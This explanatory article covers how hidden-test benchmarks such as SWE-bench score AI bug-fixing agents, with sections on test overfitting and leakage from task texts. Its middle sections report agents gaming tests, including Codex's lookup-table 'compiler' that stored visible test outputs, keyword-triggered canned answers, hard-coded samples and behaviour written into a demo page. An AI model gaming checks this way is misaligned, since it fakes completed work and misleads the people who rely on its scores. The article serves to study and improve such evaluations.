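# Hidden-test evaluation of bug-fixing agents: withheld tests, leakage and measured resolve rates

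## How a hidden-test benchmark scores a bug fix

A hidden-test benchmark for bug fixing is a collection of real bugs from software projects, each paired with tests that the AI system cannot see. Researchers use these benchmarks to measure how well AI systems fix code. The system receives a copy of the project and a written description of the bug, edits the code, and submits its changes. A grading program runs the tests. The system's resolve rate is the share of bugs it fixes, as judged by those tests. AI companies quote resolve rates when they release a model, and programmers use them to choose one.

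*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set the format with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Most later benchmarks of this kind follow its design, and several use its name.

### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ordinary software work. A repository is a project's folder of code and the history of its changes. Each entry in that history is a commit, a saved state that a developer can return to. An issue is a written report of a fault or a request. A patch is a set of changes to the code, stored as lines to add and remove. To propose a patch, a developer opens a pull request, which the project's maintainers merge if they agree. A test suite is a project's collection of small programs that check its code; each one runs some part of the code and compares the result with the expected one. A container is an isolated software environment with fixed versions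 of everything the project needs, so that a test gives the same result on different machines.

An agent is a language model that works on a task in steps, reading files, running commands and editing code. The scaffold, which many sources call the "harness", is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and retries.

### Building a task from an old fix

To build SWE-bench from real bugs, Jimenez and colleagues collected 93,139 pull requests from the 12 projects. They kept the 11,407 that the maintainers had merged, that named an issue they resolved (with a phrase such as "fixes #24"), and that changed a test file. The method depends on the test-file condition because a developer who fixes a bug often adds a test that would have caught it, and the benchmark builders can reuse that test for grading.

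A script then splits each pull request into two patches. The test patch contains the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path. The reference patch, which many sources call the "gold patch", contains all the other changes and is the human-written fix that the project accepted. The builders rewind the repository to the base commit, its state just before the pull request, which removes both the fix and the new tests. The task text consists of the issue's title and body, plus any comments posted on the issue before the pull request's first commit. The builders exclude later comments because those might describe the solution.

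The builders still have to show that the tests distinguish broken code from repaired code. They install the project at the base commit, add the test patch, run the tests and save the log. Then they apply the reference patch and rerun the same tests. Tests that fail in the first run and pass in the second are the fail-to-pass tests, which check whether the bug is fixed. Tests that pass both times are the pass-to-pass tests, which catch new damage. Any test that still fails with the reference patch in place is not used for grading.

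A candidate drops out if it has no fail-to-pass test, if it will not install, or if its first log contains the errors that typically appear when a test calls a function that does not exist yet. A solver who has read only the issue could hardly guess the original developer's arbitrary name for a new function. These checks left the 2,294 tasks, roughly one for every forty pull requests collected. The median task has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests.

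Later benchmarks kept this procedure and tightened it. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) starts from pairs of consecutive commits rather than from pull requests, and runs the tests several times to remove those that pass or fail at random. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) confirms for all 642 of its tasks that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. That is a sensible minimum, but it covers only two patches per task. Any other patch an agent writes usually gets a grade that no person has checked in advance.

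### Grading a patch

The agent works on the repository at its base commit, with the task text and without the test patch. When it has finished, the grading program needs only its patch. In the procedure of Jimenez and colleagues the program goes through these steps:

1. Restore the repository to the base commit and install the project.
2. Apply the test patch, which brings in the hidden tests.
3. Apply the agent's patch on top.
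4. Run the test files that the test patch touches, and read each test's result from the log.

If a patch did not apply, the software tried once to repair its format, and if that failed the task scored zero. Early models struggled to write patches that applied, and only about 43% of Claude 2's did in the main experiment. Current agents edit the files directly, and the evaluation software generates the patch from their changes. SWE-bench's maintainers moved grading into containers in June 2024, and Dan and colleagues also apply each patch in a fresh container that the agent has never touched.

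A task counts as resolved only if every fail-to-pass test and every pass-to-pass test passes. A test that is missing from the log counts as failed. For a benchmark of N tasks, let F<sub>i</sub> be the fail-to-pass tests of task i and P<sub>i</sub> its pass-to-pass tests. The resolve rate R is then

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i, \qquad r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if every test in } F_i \text{ and } P_i \text{ passes} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

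The benchmark gives no partial credit, so an agent that fixes the bug but breaks one of 51 older tests scores zero, the same as an agent that did nothing.

N, the number of tasks, varies between published scores. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used subset, has 500 tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group leaves out 16 of them because they do not run reliably on its machines, and OpenAI scored its model GPT-5 on 477. An agent that resolves 400 tasks has a resolve rate of 80.0% if N is 500 and 83.9% if N is 477. A gap of a few points between two scores may therefore come from different lists of tasks.

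The pass-to-pass tests also cover less than their purpose suggests, because they come from the test files that the original developer changed (Brand and Denain, 2025, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*). A patch that breaks something in a distant part of the project can therefore still count as a success.

"Hidden" means only that the agent is not shown the tests during the run. SWE-bench publishes the test patch, the lists of graded tests and the reference patch for each task. The reference patch carries the note "don't look at this if you're trying to solve the problem".

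### One task from start to finish

Django, a Python framework for building websites, supplies nearly half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One of them, django__django-11451, concerns the login code.

A Django site can offer several ways to log in, each handled by a component called an authentication backend. The standard backend takes a username and a password, looks the user up in the database and checks the password. Augustin's ticket in Django's issue tracker, *ModelBackend.authenticate() shouldn't make a database query when username is None*, reports that this backend queries the database even when it has received no username, which typically happens when the credentials are meant for a different backend. It searches for a user whose name is empty, although no such user can exist, and then runs the password hasher, a function that scrambles a password for comparison and takes a lot of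 computation.

Augustin had noticed the stray query while writing tests for another login package. Django runs the hasher for unknown users on purpose, so that an outsider cannot tell from the response time which usernames exist. But Augustin argued in the ticket that this protection is irrelevant to a login through a different backend, whose timing differs anyway. The ticket led to pull request 11451 in June 2019, and the task's name includes that number.

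The reference patch, which OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces, adds two lines:

```python
if username is None or password is None:
    return
```

If either value is missing, the function stops. Augustin had proposed these two lines in the ticket, so an agent that reads its task text closely will find the answer there.

The position of the added lines matters as much as their content. Some sites identify users by email address instead of username, so the login function begins with a fallback that looks for a value under the site's chosen field if it receives no username. Django's developers added the fallback after Christie complained in *Explain correct `authenticate` usage with custom user model* that the right way to log in on such a site was not obvious. The reference patch puts its check after the fallback and before the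 database lookup.

The test for the new behaviour appears in Debian's *test_auth_backends.py*, a copy of Django's test file from a later release. It swaps in a password hasher that counts its own calls, then makes three login attempts, one with no credentials, one with only a username and one with only a password. It passes only if none of them causes a database query or a call to the hasher. The test fits the fail-to-pass pattern. It fails on the old code, which queries the database on every attempt, and passes with the reference patch, which makes the function return early each time.

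Suppose an agent writes the check as two conditions, one for the username and one for the password, and places both below the fallback. Its code differs from the reference but behaves identically, so all the tests pass and the task counts as resolved.

Now suppose another agent writes exactly the two lines of the reference patch but puts them at the top of the function, above the fallback. The new test still passes. But the same file contains a test that logs a user in with an email address and a password, and no username. The misplaced check rejects this login before the fallback checks the email address. The login worked before the patch, so a pass-to-pass test now fails and the task scores zero. GPT-5.2 put the lines in this position when OpenAI asked it to recall the fix from memory. OpenAI describes the result as the exact reference patch, although the two correct lines are in the wrong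 place.

Another plausible error is to take the ticket's title literally and check only the username. The table shows a hand trace of each of these patches through the code.

| Patch | No credentials | Username only | Password only | Email login | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (old code) | query | query | query | works | not resolved |
| Both values checked, below the fallback | no query | no query | no query | works | resolved |
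| Username alone checked, below the fallback | no query | query | no query | works | not resolved |
| Both values checked, above the fallback | no query | no query | no query | broken | not resolved |

The Django fix is slightly smaller than the typical fix in its benchmark. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports that the median reference patch in SWE-bench Verified adds four lines and removes two, and that 429 of the 500 patches change only one file.

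### How a score can go wrong

Ideally, under the definition that Dan and colleagues use, all patches that meet the instruction would pass and all others would fail. In practice, the tests may accept wrong patches or reject correct ones. If the hidden test in the Django task had made only the attempt without credentials, it would have accepted the patch that checks only the username. The fix may also leak through the task text, the model's training data, or something the agent finds while it works, and a pass is then weak evidence of the ability to find a bug. A score also belongs to a model and a scaffold together, on a particular run. With other tools, or on a second try, the same model might put the two lines of the Django fix somewhere else.

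### From SWE-bench to SWE-Bench Pro V2

The benchmarks in this family use different tasks, and the scores below also come from different scaffolds, so the scores do not form a single trend.

When SWE-bench appeared in October 2023, the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. It wrote each patch in a single attempt, using the issue and files picked by a keyword search, rather than working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues supplied exactly the files that the reference patch edits, Claude 2 still resolved only 4.8%. Scaffolds that let a model explore the repository came soon after, and Deng and colleagues note that one of them, SWE-agent, raised the resolve rate to 12.5%.

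In August 2024 OpenAI and the SWE-bench team released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed a review by software engineers. Three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark. GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the new set with a scaffold called Agentless, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*. By July 2025 a scaffold of 100 lines of Python had reached 65%. The top score was 80.9% in February 2026, when OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contaminated training data.

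Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro in 2025 as a harder successor, with 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. Its reference patches average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Deng and colleagues report a top score of 43.6% on the public tasks, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 17.8% on 276 tasks from startups' private code, by Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5, run at the same setting on both sets, scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on the private ones.

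SWE-Bench Pro V2 followed in October 2026, after Dan and colleagues had repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks. Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's scaffold Claude Code, resolves all but four of the new set's 642 tasks (99.4%). The weakest of the 11 systems compared, Claude Haiku 5.5 with a minimal scaffold, resolves 87.2%. Dan and colleagues also picked out 51 difficult tasks to better distinguish the systems. Haiku 5.5 resolves 52.9% of these and Opus 5 resolves 98.0%.

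## Why the grading tests are withheld

Hidden-test benchmarks withhold the grading tests because an agent that had them would run them after each edit and stop once they passed. Tests check only a few of the inputs that a program will receive, so a patch can pass all of them without fixing the bug. Such a patch overfits, meaning that it passes the tests used to develop it but fails other tests of the same behaviour. Researchers measured this problem in repair tools that predate language models.

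### Repair tools before language models

GenProg, a much-studied repair tool for C programs, starts with a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It creates variants of the program by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the code, then runs the tests on each variant. It builds on the variants that pass more tests and stops when one passes them all. Most early evaluations of such tools counted a bug as fixed once a variant passed all of these tests.

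In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues judged patches using tests that the repair tools had not received. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small programs that students had written for an introductory course. Each program had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the assignment text, and a tool generated most of the other to exercise every branch of a model solution. When the repair tool GenProg worked from the instructor's tests, its median patch passed all of those tests but only 75.0% of the other suite. A second repair tool, TrpAutoRepair, had the same median. If a program already passed most of its tests, both tools were more likely to make it worse than better.

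One assignment asked for the median of three integers. A student's version returned no answer when the first number was the largest and the third was the median. Working from the six generated tests, GenProg removed one of the student's conditions and inserted this check:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The second number is smaller than the first in only one of the six tests, and in that test the third number happens to be the median. The patched program therefore passes all six. But for the inputs 6, 2 and 8 it returns 8, where the student's version correctly returned 6. On the instructor's seven tests, the patch lowers the program's score from six to five.

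The students overfit too. An automatic grader told them only how many of the instructor's tests they passed, but their final programs still often failed the generated tests. Smith and colleagues found no significant difference between students and tools. Hiding the test code was not enough to prevent overfitting when the students could resubmit and see the new count.

Results on large programs were worse. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined GenProg's reported success on 55 of 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, no patch produced the right output even on the tests used to approve it, because some test scripts checked only that the program exited without an error code. GenProg had correctly fixed two bugs. Of its 110 patches that did pass the tests, 104 amounted to deleting functionality.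 The team built Kali, a tool that can only delete functionality. Kali found passing patches for 27 bugs, compared with 18 for GenProg, and its patches were correct for three. When the team added tests that exposed the bad patches and ran GenProg again, it found no patches.

Le, Thung and colleagues also found overfitting in tools that derive patches by logical analysis instead of trial and error. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) argues that overfitting is unavoidable wherever tests stand in for a full specification.

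### Language models and visible tests

Unlike GenProg, a language model can work from the bug report as well as the tests. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) examined whether this prevents overfitting to the tests. For each of 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, one program wrote a patch from the issue and another wrote a test from the same issue. When both programs used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 229 patches passed their generated test, but 50 of them (21.8%) failed the hidden tests. With GPT-4o the share was 33.0%. The model had not seen the generated tests when it wrote these patches, so the figures mainly show that passing a generated test is weak evidence that a patch is correct.

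The team then showed the model the failing generated test and let it revise the code or the test for up to 15 rounds. Another 22 of Claude's patches then passed the generated tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. That is a much higher share, though these tasks were probably harder, since the first attempt had failed on them. The net gain was five resolved tasks. Revealing the hidden tests raised the number of tasks Claude resolved only from 229 to 243, or about three percentage points. These are old models, and a current agent may get more from a test it can run.

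*SWE-bench Science* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from 119 tasks in scientific software. The agent sees a public set of tests, and the grader holds a private set that varies details such as data sizes, boundary values and the order of inputs. Across eight agents, the average public score ranges from 93.3% to 100%, so the public tests barely distinguish them. The agents pass every private test on between 14.3% and 47.9% of tasks. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averages 96.6% on the public tests and 75.1% on the private ones.

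A gap like this does not prove that the agent was fitting its code to the visible tests. Xu and colleagues sorted 58 failed repairs from Claude Opus 5 by cause. Two treated only the visible symptom, and 11 handled the observed case but not its variants. The other 45 rested on a wrong scientific idea or left part of the system unrepaired.

The same caution applies to *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), which sets agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a specification and visible tests of single features. The held-out tests combine those features, as the specification requires. In the database task, for instance, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a held-out test does both in one query. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings. On tasks under 10,000 lines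 of code, the held-out score was at most 21 points lower than the visible score. On tasks over 25,000 lines, the gap reached 100 points.

One of the widest gaps between visible and held-out scores came from a task to write a C compiler. OpenAI's agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program that managed the run selected the table because it had the higher visible score.

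Zhao and colleagues' own inspection found that deliberate exploits like the table were rare. More often, the agent had built features that worked alone but failed together, which can also happen in an honest programmer's unfinished program. They call the whole gap "reward hacking", meaning that an agent raises its score without doing the intended work, but that label is too broad. Adding tests of combined features to the visible suite did not reliably help. It cut the gap on a database task from 35 points to 9 but widened it by 25 points on the compiler.

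A fairer comparison needs visible and held-out cases of equal difficulty. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison in five tasks that ask a coding agent to improve another agent, drawing both sets of cases from one pool. The versions selected for grading gained 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the held-out ones. In one of these tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote canned instructions triggered by keywords from the visible task categories. Its score rose 59.4 points on the visible cases and fell 15.1 on the held-out ones.

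Another ten tasks in AgentSWE ask for a complete new agent, with two sample cases to develop against. Eleven of the 50 runs finished with at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, but they averaged 9.9 on the held-out cases. The average for all 50 runs was 11.2, so runs with high sample scores did no better than the rest. The held-out cases in these tasks deliberately cover requirements that the samples omit, and much of the drop probably reflects requirements that the runs didn't implement. At least one of the eleven had hard-coded its two samples.

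### When the agent sees only the results

An agent can tailor its work to the tests without reading them. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild a web component, an interactive data table, as a reusable library in a different programming framework. The grading suite's 222 tests ran against a demo page that was supposed to use the library. In some runs, the agent had no access to the suite. In others, it could run the suite and see the names of failing tests, but not the test code. For the runs with access, one version of the prompt described the suite as "a development aid, not as the goal", and a looser version omitted that warning. Each agent made three runs per condition.

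| Access to the tests | Model | Tests passed, of 222 | Runs with part of the library unused or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 165–189 | 0 of 3 |
| None | GPT-5.5 | 148–173 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 0 of 3 |
| Results, with warning | GPT-5.5 | 161–222 | 2 of 3 |
| Results, no warning | Claude Opus 4.7 | 222 | 2 of 3 |
| Results, no warning | GPT-5.5 | 221–222 | 3 of 3 |

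Without access to the test suite, all six runs produced a real but incomplete library. With access, 11 of 12 runs passed at least 221 tests, and the other, which never ran the suite, passed 161. But in seven of the 12, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demo page, leaving that part of the library unused or absent. One GPT-5.5 run delivered no library. The researchers confirmed the pattern by disabling library functions. In another GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off. In a Claude run whose demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

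The experiment covers only one task with 18 runs, so the frequencies mean little, and tests that check only a demo page encourage the shortcut. Test access also helped some runs. Four of the Claude runs with access produced a working library that passed all 222 tests, and no run without access came close.

### What the agent can still see and run

An agent on SWE-bench can still run the project's existing test suite as often as it likes, but it does not know which of those tests will count towards its grade. In the Django example, an agent that put its check above the fallback could have run the existing login tests and seen the email login fail. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) notes that with the scaffold SWE-agent, the model decides which tests to run and when.

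Existing tests rarely cover the reported bug, so agents often write a reproduction test, which fails while the bug is present and should pass once it is fixed. According to *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026), several strong models commonly write tests on SWE-bench Verified even when the scaffold does not require it. However, an agent may misunderstand the intended behaviour, write a test that expects the wrong behaviour, and then change the code to pass that test.

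The evidence that writing these tests produces more fixes is weak. In *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction Test in Agentic Program Repair*, Cheng, Tufano and colleagues (2026) ran Google's repair agent, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, 20 times per setting on each of 120 internal bugs. They counted a bug as fixed if a patch passed the developer's own test, which the agent never saw. The agent fixed about as many bugs when asked for a fix alone as when asked for a fix and a test, and writing the test first made little difference. In AgentSWE, telling the agent to write and run extra cases raised the average score from 39.2 to 48.9 on one task and from 29.6 to 31.2 on another, but both increases were within the variation between runs.

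Reproduction tests are more useful for choosing among finished patches. When Cheng and colleagues let the agent choose its own order of work, 18% of all its patches passed the developer's test. The rate was 44% among patches for which the agent's own test failed on the old code and passed on the new. The advantage held when they compared patches for the same bug, so it isn't only because easy bugs are easier to test. The other 56% of these self-tested patches still failed, and one cause the team found was overfitting to the agent's own test.

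### Don't programmers see their tests?

A benchmark with hidden tests can look like an artificial exam, because a working programmer can normally read and run every test in the project. Some teams write the acceptance tests, which define when the work is done, before the code.

Ahmed and colleagues point out that most open issues come without a test to check the fix, and that SWE-bench withholds its tests to reproduce this situation. Developers usually write the test alongside the fix or afterwards, if they write one at all. Cheng and colleagues found that 39% of human-written fixes for one common kind of crash at Google in 2024 included a change to a test. Withholding the tests therefore puts an agent in a position much like that of a maintainer, who has a report and the existing code and learns only later, from reviewers and users, whether the fix was right.

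Withholding the tests only partly reproduces the conditions of real bug fixing. A maintainer can ask the reporter a question or revise the patch after a review, while the agent submits once. A hidden test may also require a detail that nobody could infer from the report. Some programming work also begins with a visible failing test, such as repairing a change that an automated check has rejected. A resolve rate on hidden tests probably understates how well an agent would do on such work.

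Benchmarks can also show agents some tests, as long as they grade with different ones. Xu and colleagues pair public tests with private ones. Visible examples can help an agent do the job properly. When Wang and colleagues supplied two sample cases instead of none for a tool that translates scientific documents, the average score on unseen cases rose from 0 to 34.3, but two more samples brought no further improvement.

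## What the agent is told about the bug

An agent that can't see the tests has to work out what to fix from the task text and the code. Benchmarks differ in how much that text contains, from nothing to the fix itself, and changing the text can shift the resolve rate by tens of percentage points.

### From no report to a stated fix

The Django login bug from the first section illustrates the range. The wordings in the table are illustrations, not quotations.

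| Type of task text | Possible wording for the Django bug |
|---|---|
| No report | Find and fix the bugs in this repository. |
| Symptom description | When people log in through our other login system, the site makes an extra database query and the login is slow. |
| Symptom and location | `ModelBackend.authenticate()` queries the database even when it receives no username. |
| Full specification | If the username or password is missing, `authenticate()` must return nothing, without a database query or a call to the password hasher. Logins by email address must still work. |
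| Stated fix | Add `if username is None or password is None: return` below the fallback that looks for an email address. |

A symptom description covers what goes wrong, but not where the cause is or how to fix it. A full specification lists the required behaviour in detail. If the hidden tests call new functions, it also has to include their names. The last row is an example of description leakage, in which the task text reveals part of the fix or of the hidden tests.

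Real issues often mix these types. In the ticket for the Django bug, Augustin names the function in the title and proposes the two lines of the fix in the body.

### The same bugs with different texts

*SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how much the text matters, through an experiment that kept the bugs the same and changed what the agent knew about them. The benchmark normally supplies no bug reports. Lieret, Ma and colleagues collected 4,068 bugs from 100 open-source projects, estimated when each bug entered the code and when a developer fixed it, and chose a commit in each project at which many of the bugs were present at once. The agent receives the code at that commit, without its later history or internet access, and has to fix as many bugs as it can. Each bug has its own hidden tests, which come from the developer's fix.

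An agent without a bug report can only fix bugs it can recognise. Lieret and colleagues therefore kept a bug only if three language models all judged that a reader of the repository could work out the correct behaviour, for instance from the documentation or the existing tests. One function in SciPy, a scientific computing library, checked its first input for missing values twice and never checked the second, which looks like a typing error. A bug in pandas, a data analysis library, is harder to see. A function that builds a series of dates ignored the number in a time step such as "every 3 days". No line of its code looked odd, and an agent could only find the fault by comparing the code with the documentation.

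GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the seven models tested, resolved 4.7% of all the bugs. Lieret and colleagues then gave Sol and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna various kinds of help on 20 of the projects, which contain 684 bugs. The file names and line ranges in the table are those that the reference patches change. One run normally covers all the bugs in a project, but in two conditions each bug had its own run.

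| Information given to the agent | Sol, bugs resolved | Luna, bugs resolved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 2.0% |
| File names | 11.0% | 4.8% |
| Line ranges | 19.2% | 10.7% |
| Line ranges, one run per bug | 39.2% | 31.3% |
| Issue texts | 75.3% | 36.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges | 78.1% | 43.8% |
| Issue texts and line ranges, one run per bug | 87.3% | 82.9% |

Lieret and colleagues conclude that identifying and locating a bug is harder than repairing it. Their figures support a more exact claim, that knowing the location helped much less than knowing the symptom. In two of the conditions, Sol had the exact lines and a separate run for each bug. It resolved 39.2% of the bugs without the issue text and 87.3% with it. Luna's rate rose by more, from 31.3% to 82.9%. Adding line ranges to the issue texts raised Sol's rate by less than three points and Luna's by seven. Agents often cannot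 tell what is wrong from the location alone, though they can usually find the location once they know the symptom.

The gap between the two models also depended on how much help they got. When they handled all of a project's issues in one run, Sol resolved about twice as many bugs as Luna. When they got the issue text, the lines and a separate run for each bug, the difference was 4.4 points. A benchmark with very helpful task texts may therefore show two models as nearly equal when they would differ a lot on harder instructions.

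### What the experiment leaves open

The jump from 4.8% to 75.3% needs careful reading, because SWE-sweep gives credit only for bugs that a developer later fixed. Without reports, Sol resolved about 190 of the recorded bugs, but language models acting as judges counted between 3,843 and 4,427 attempted fixes in its patches across the 100 projects. The judges did not check whether the other fixes worked, but some of these fixes may have repaired real bugs that nobody had reported. An issue text therefore helps the agent both by explaining a fault and by identifying which of the project's many faults the tests will check. The comparison at fixed line ranges largely avoids this problem, because the agent already knows which code is at fault.

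Some of the "issue texts" may also contain more than a user's report, because Lieret and colleagues drew their bug descriptions from issues, comments, pull requests and commit messages. Developers usually explain the fix when they open a pull request, so part of the 75.3% could come from description leakage.

Each prompt with a hint also gave the number of bugs in the project, which might lead an agent to keep looking. Without hints, agents stopped early. The longest run in the main experiment used 648 of the 1,000 available steps.

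If a patch breaks any existing test, the scoring rule counts every fix in that run as failed. One mistake can therefore cancel dozens of good fixes in a shared run, but only one in a separate run. The gain from separate runs may reflect this rule as well as the difficulty of working on many bugs at once.

The 20 projects were the first in a list, not a random sample, although Sol's rate on them without help (4.8%) was close to its rate on all 100 (4.7%). The selection of bugs probably matters more, because the three language models rejected 40% of the candidates on the grounds that the repository alone did not clearly show the correct behaviour. An agent without a report would have even less information about how to fix bugs like those.

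### Files without symptoms

*Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap on a second benchmark, Active-SWE, with other bugs and models. The agent receives a list of files to review, which are the files the reference patch changes, but no account of what is wrong with them. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 20.0% of the 400 tasks.

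On a subset of the tasks, Li and colleagues ran three models with and without the original issue reports. With the reports, all three resolved between 57% and 59% of the tasks. Without them, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 26% and GLM-5.2 resolved 17%, with the third model in between. As in SWE-sweep, the reports raised the scores and hid differences between models.

Even the list of files is a substantial hint. Li and colleagues also tried GLM-5.2 on two small projects, pflag and Click, each with ten recorded bugs. The agent resolved none of the 20 bugs when it reviewed a whole project in one run, and three when it worked through the files a few at a time. The sample is tiny, but the result is consistent with the low scores on SWE-sweep, where the agent has to search projects of up to 1.9 million lines.

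### When the program shows the symptom

An agent can sometimes discover the symptom itself by running the program. *BuggyMLE* (Wu, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in 22 machine-learning projects in which a language model had planted bugs. Each project trains a model and prints a validation score, which measures how well the model does on data set aside for checking. The agent receives the code with no description of the bugs. The grader scores the repaired project on separate test data and uses a language model to check that each planted bug is gone.

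With one bug per project in BuggyMLE, Claude Opus 5.5 fully repaired 21 of the 22, far above any result on SWE-sweep. A bug is therefore not always hard to find without a report. However, the projects and scoring differ, and planted bugs may be easier to spot than natural ones. The agent in BuggyMLE can also watch a number while it works.

Wu and colleagues tested how much such a signal matters by separating visible bugs, which lower the validation score, from silent bugs, which harm only the predictions on the test data. One silent bug shifted the label numbering by one, which left the validation score at 0.953 but reduced the test score to 0.017. All ten models that the team examined bug by bug resolved a substantially smaller share of the silent bugs than of the visible ones.

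The results with ten planted bugs per project support the same conclusion. After Claude Opus 5.5 had finished, the 22 projects reached 92.2% of their original test score on average, but only three had all ten bugs fixed. An agent has little reason to keep searching once the score looks normal.

### When the description contains the fix

At the other end of the range, the task text states the solution, as it often did in the original SWE-bench. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 tasks on which the scaffold SWE-agent, running GPT-4, had passed every test. For 82 of these tasks (32.7%), the issue or its comments stated the solution. In an issue for SymPy, a Python library for algebra, the reporter had pasted the exact code change. The problem remained in SWE-bench Verified because its reviewers had looked for unclear issues and unfair tests rather than stated solutions.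 Of the same agent's 112 passing patches on that benchmark, 37 were for tasks with a stated solution.

Aleithan and colleagues report that the agent's resolve rate on the full benchmark falls from 12.47% to 3.97% when suspicious passes are no longer counted. Leakage accounts for only part of this drop, since the rate would be 8.9% if only the 82 leaked tasks were reclassified as failures. The 3.97% also excludes 78 patches that passed weak tests but were wrong, incomplete or in the wrong place, and 35 tasks that the benchmark listed as resolved without confirmation in their logs. Elsewhere they report 5.49%, which appears to count those 35 tasks as resolved.

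Even this figure probably overstates the effect. It is correct only if the agent would have failed every leaked task without the hint, and GPT-4 might have solved some of them anyway. The team also searched for leaks only among the tasks the agent had resolved. If a third of the unresolved tasks also contained the fix, the leaks would not have helped much. Removing the stated fixes from the texts and running the agent again would be a fairer test.

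Aleithan and colleagues built a new benchmark from issues with no stated solution, and the same agent resolved 0.55% of them. But they also chose issues newer than the models' training data, so the lack of stated solutions may not be the only reason for the low score.

They describe passes on leaked tasks as "cheating", in quotation marks. The word is too strong, since the agent is only reading its instructions. People who report bugs often suggest a fix, and a sensible maintainer would use a good one. The agent still has to apply the fix correctly. In the Django task, the two lines from Augustin's ticket break logins by email address if the agent puts them above the fallback. A pass on such a task shows that the agent can judge and apply a suggestion, which is useful, but it is weak evidence that the agent could have found the cause of the bug.

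### Stating the behaviour and not the code

Benchmark builders can rewrite task texts to remove such hints. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-Bench Pro, their engineers followed one rule for every text. The text must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the patch implements it.

One example comes from Tutanota, an encrypted email program. When decryption fails, its encryption library raises a `CryptoError`, but the rest of the program expects its own, different error type with the same name. The original text included an instruction to update the error-handling block around the call to `aes256Decrypt` in the function `decrypt`. This gave away the location and the kind of change, and left the agent only a few lines to write.

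The new text describes the result. An error from the encryption library must reach the rest of the program as the program's own `CryptoError`, and the code that manages saved logins must turn that into a `KeyPermanentlyInvalidatedError`. The agent now has to work out where the first error should become the second.

The new text is still far from a symptom description. A user would report that the program cannot open a saved login, without knowing which internal errors were involved. The text has to name those errors because the hidden tests check for them. This limits the rule's effect, because when tests examine a program's internal parts, the text must state internal behaviour and so reveal something about the design of the fix.

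Engineers and automated reviewers often disagreed about what counts as behaviour and what counts as implementation. The engineers rejected the automated audit's complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints were about alleged leakage.

Most of the rewriting in SWE-Bench Pro V2 made the texts more explicit. In 119 tasks, the main repair addressed a requirement that the tests enforced but the text omitted, usually by adding a short statement of an exact value, name or order. Leakage was the main reason for repair in another 18. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests checked a detail so specific to the reference patch that stating it would have revealed the solution.

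### Vague reports and fixed tests

These repairs show a trade-off between realism and fairness. A short, vague text leaks less and resembles what users write, but it allows more than one reasonable fix, and a fixed set of tests may accept only one. For example, OpenAI reproduces an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, which reports that a function accepts an argument called `copy` but ignores it. A developer could either make the argument work or remove it, and no single test of the argument would suit both fixes.

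Adding detail to the bug description makes hidden tests fairer, but it also gives the agent hints. Even a detailed description doesn't guarantee a fair test. SWE-Bench Pro had detailed specifications from the start, yet OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the texts short and changes the tests instead. Its 100 tasks, half of them public, include bug reports and feature requests. Snorkel AI took the bug tasks from pull requests whose authors had needed logs, performance measurements or repeated trials to find the cause.

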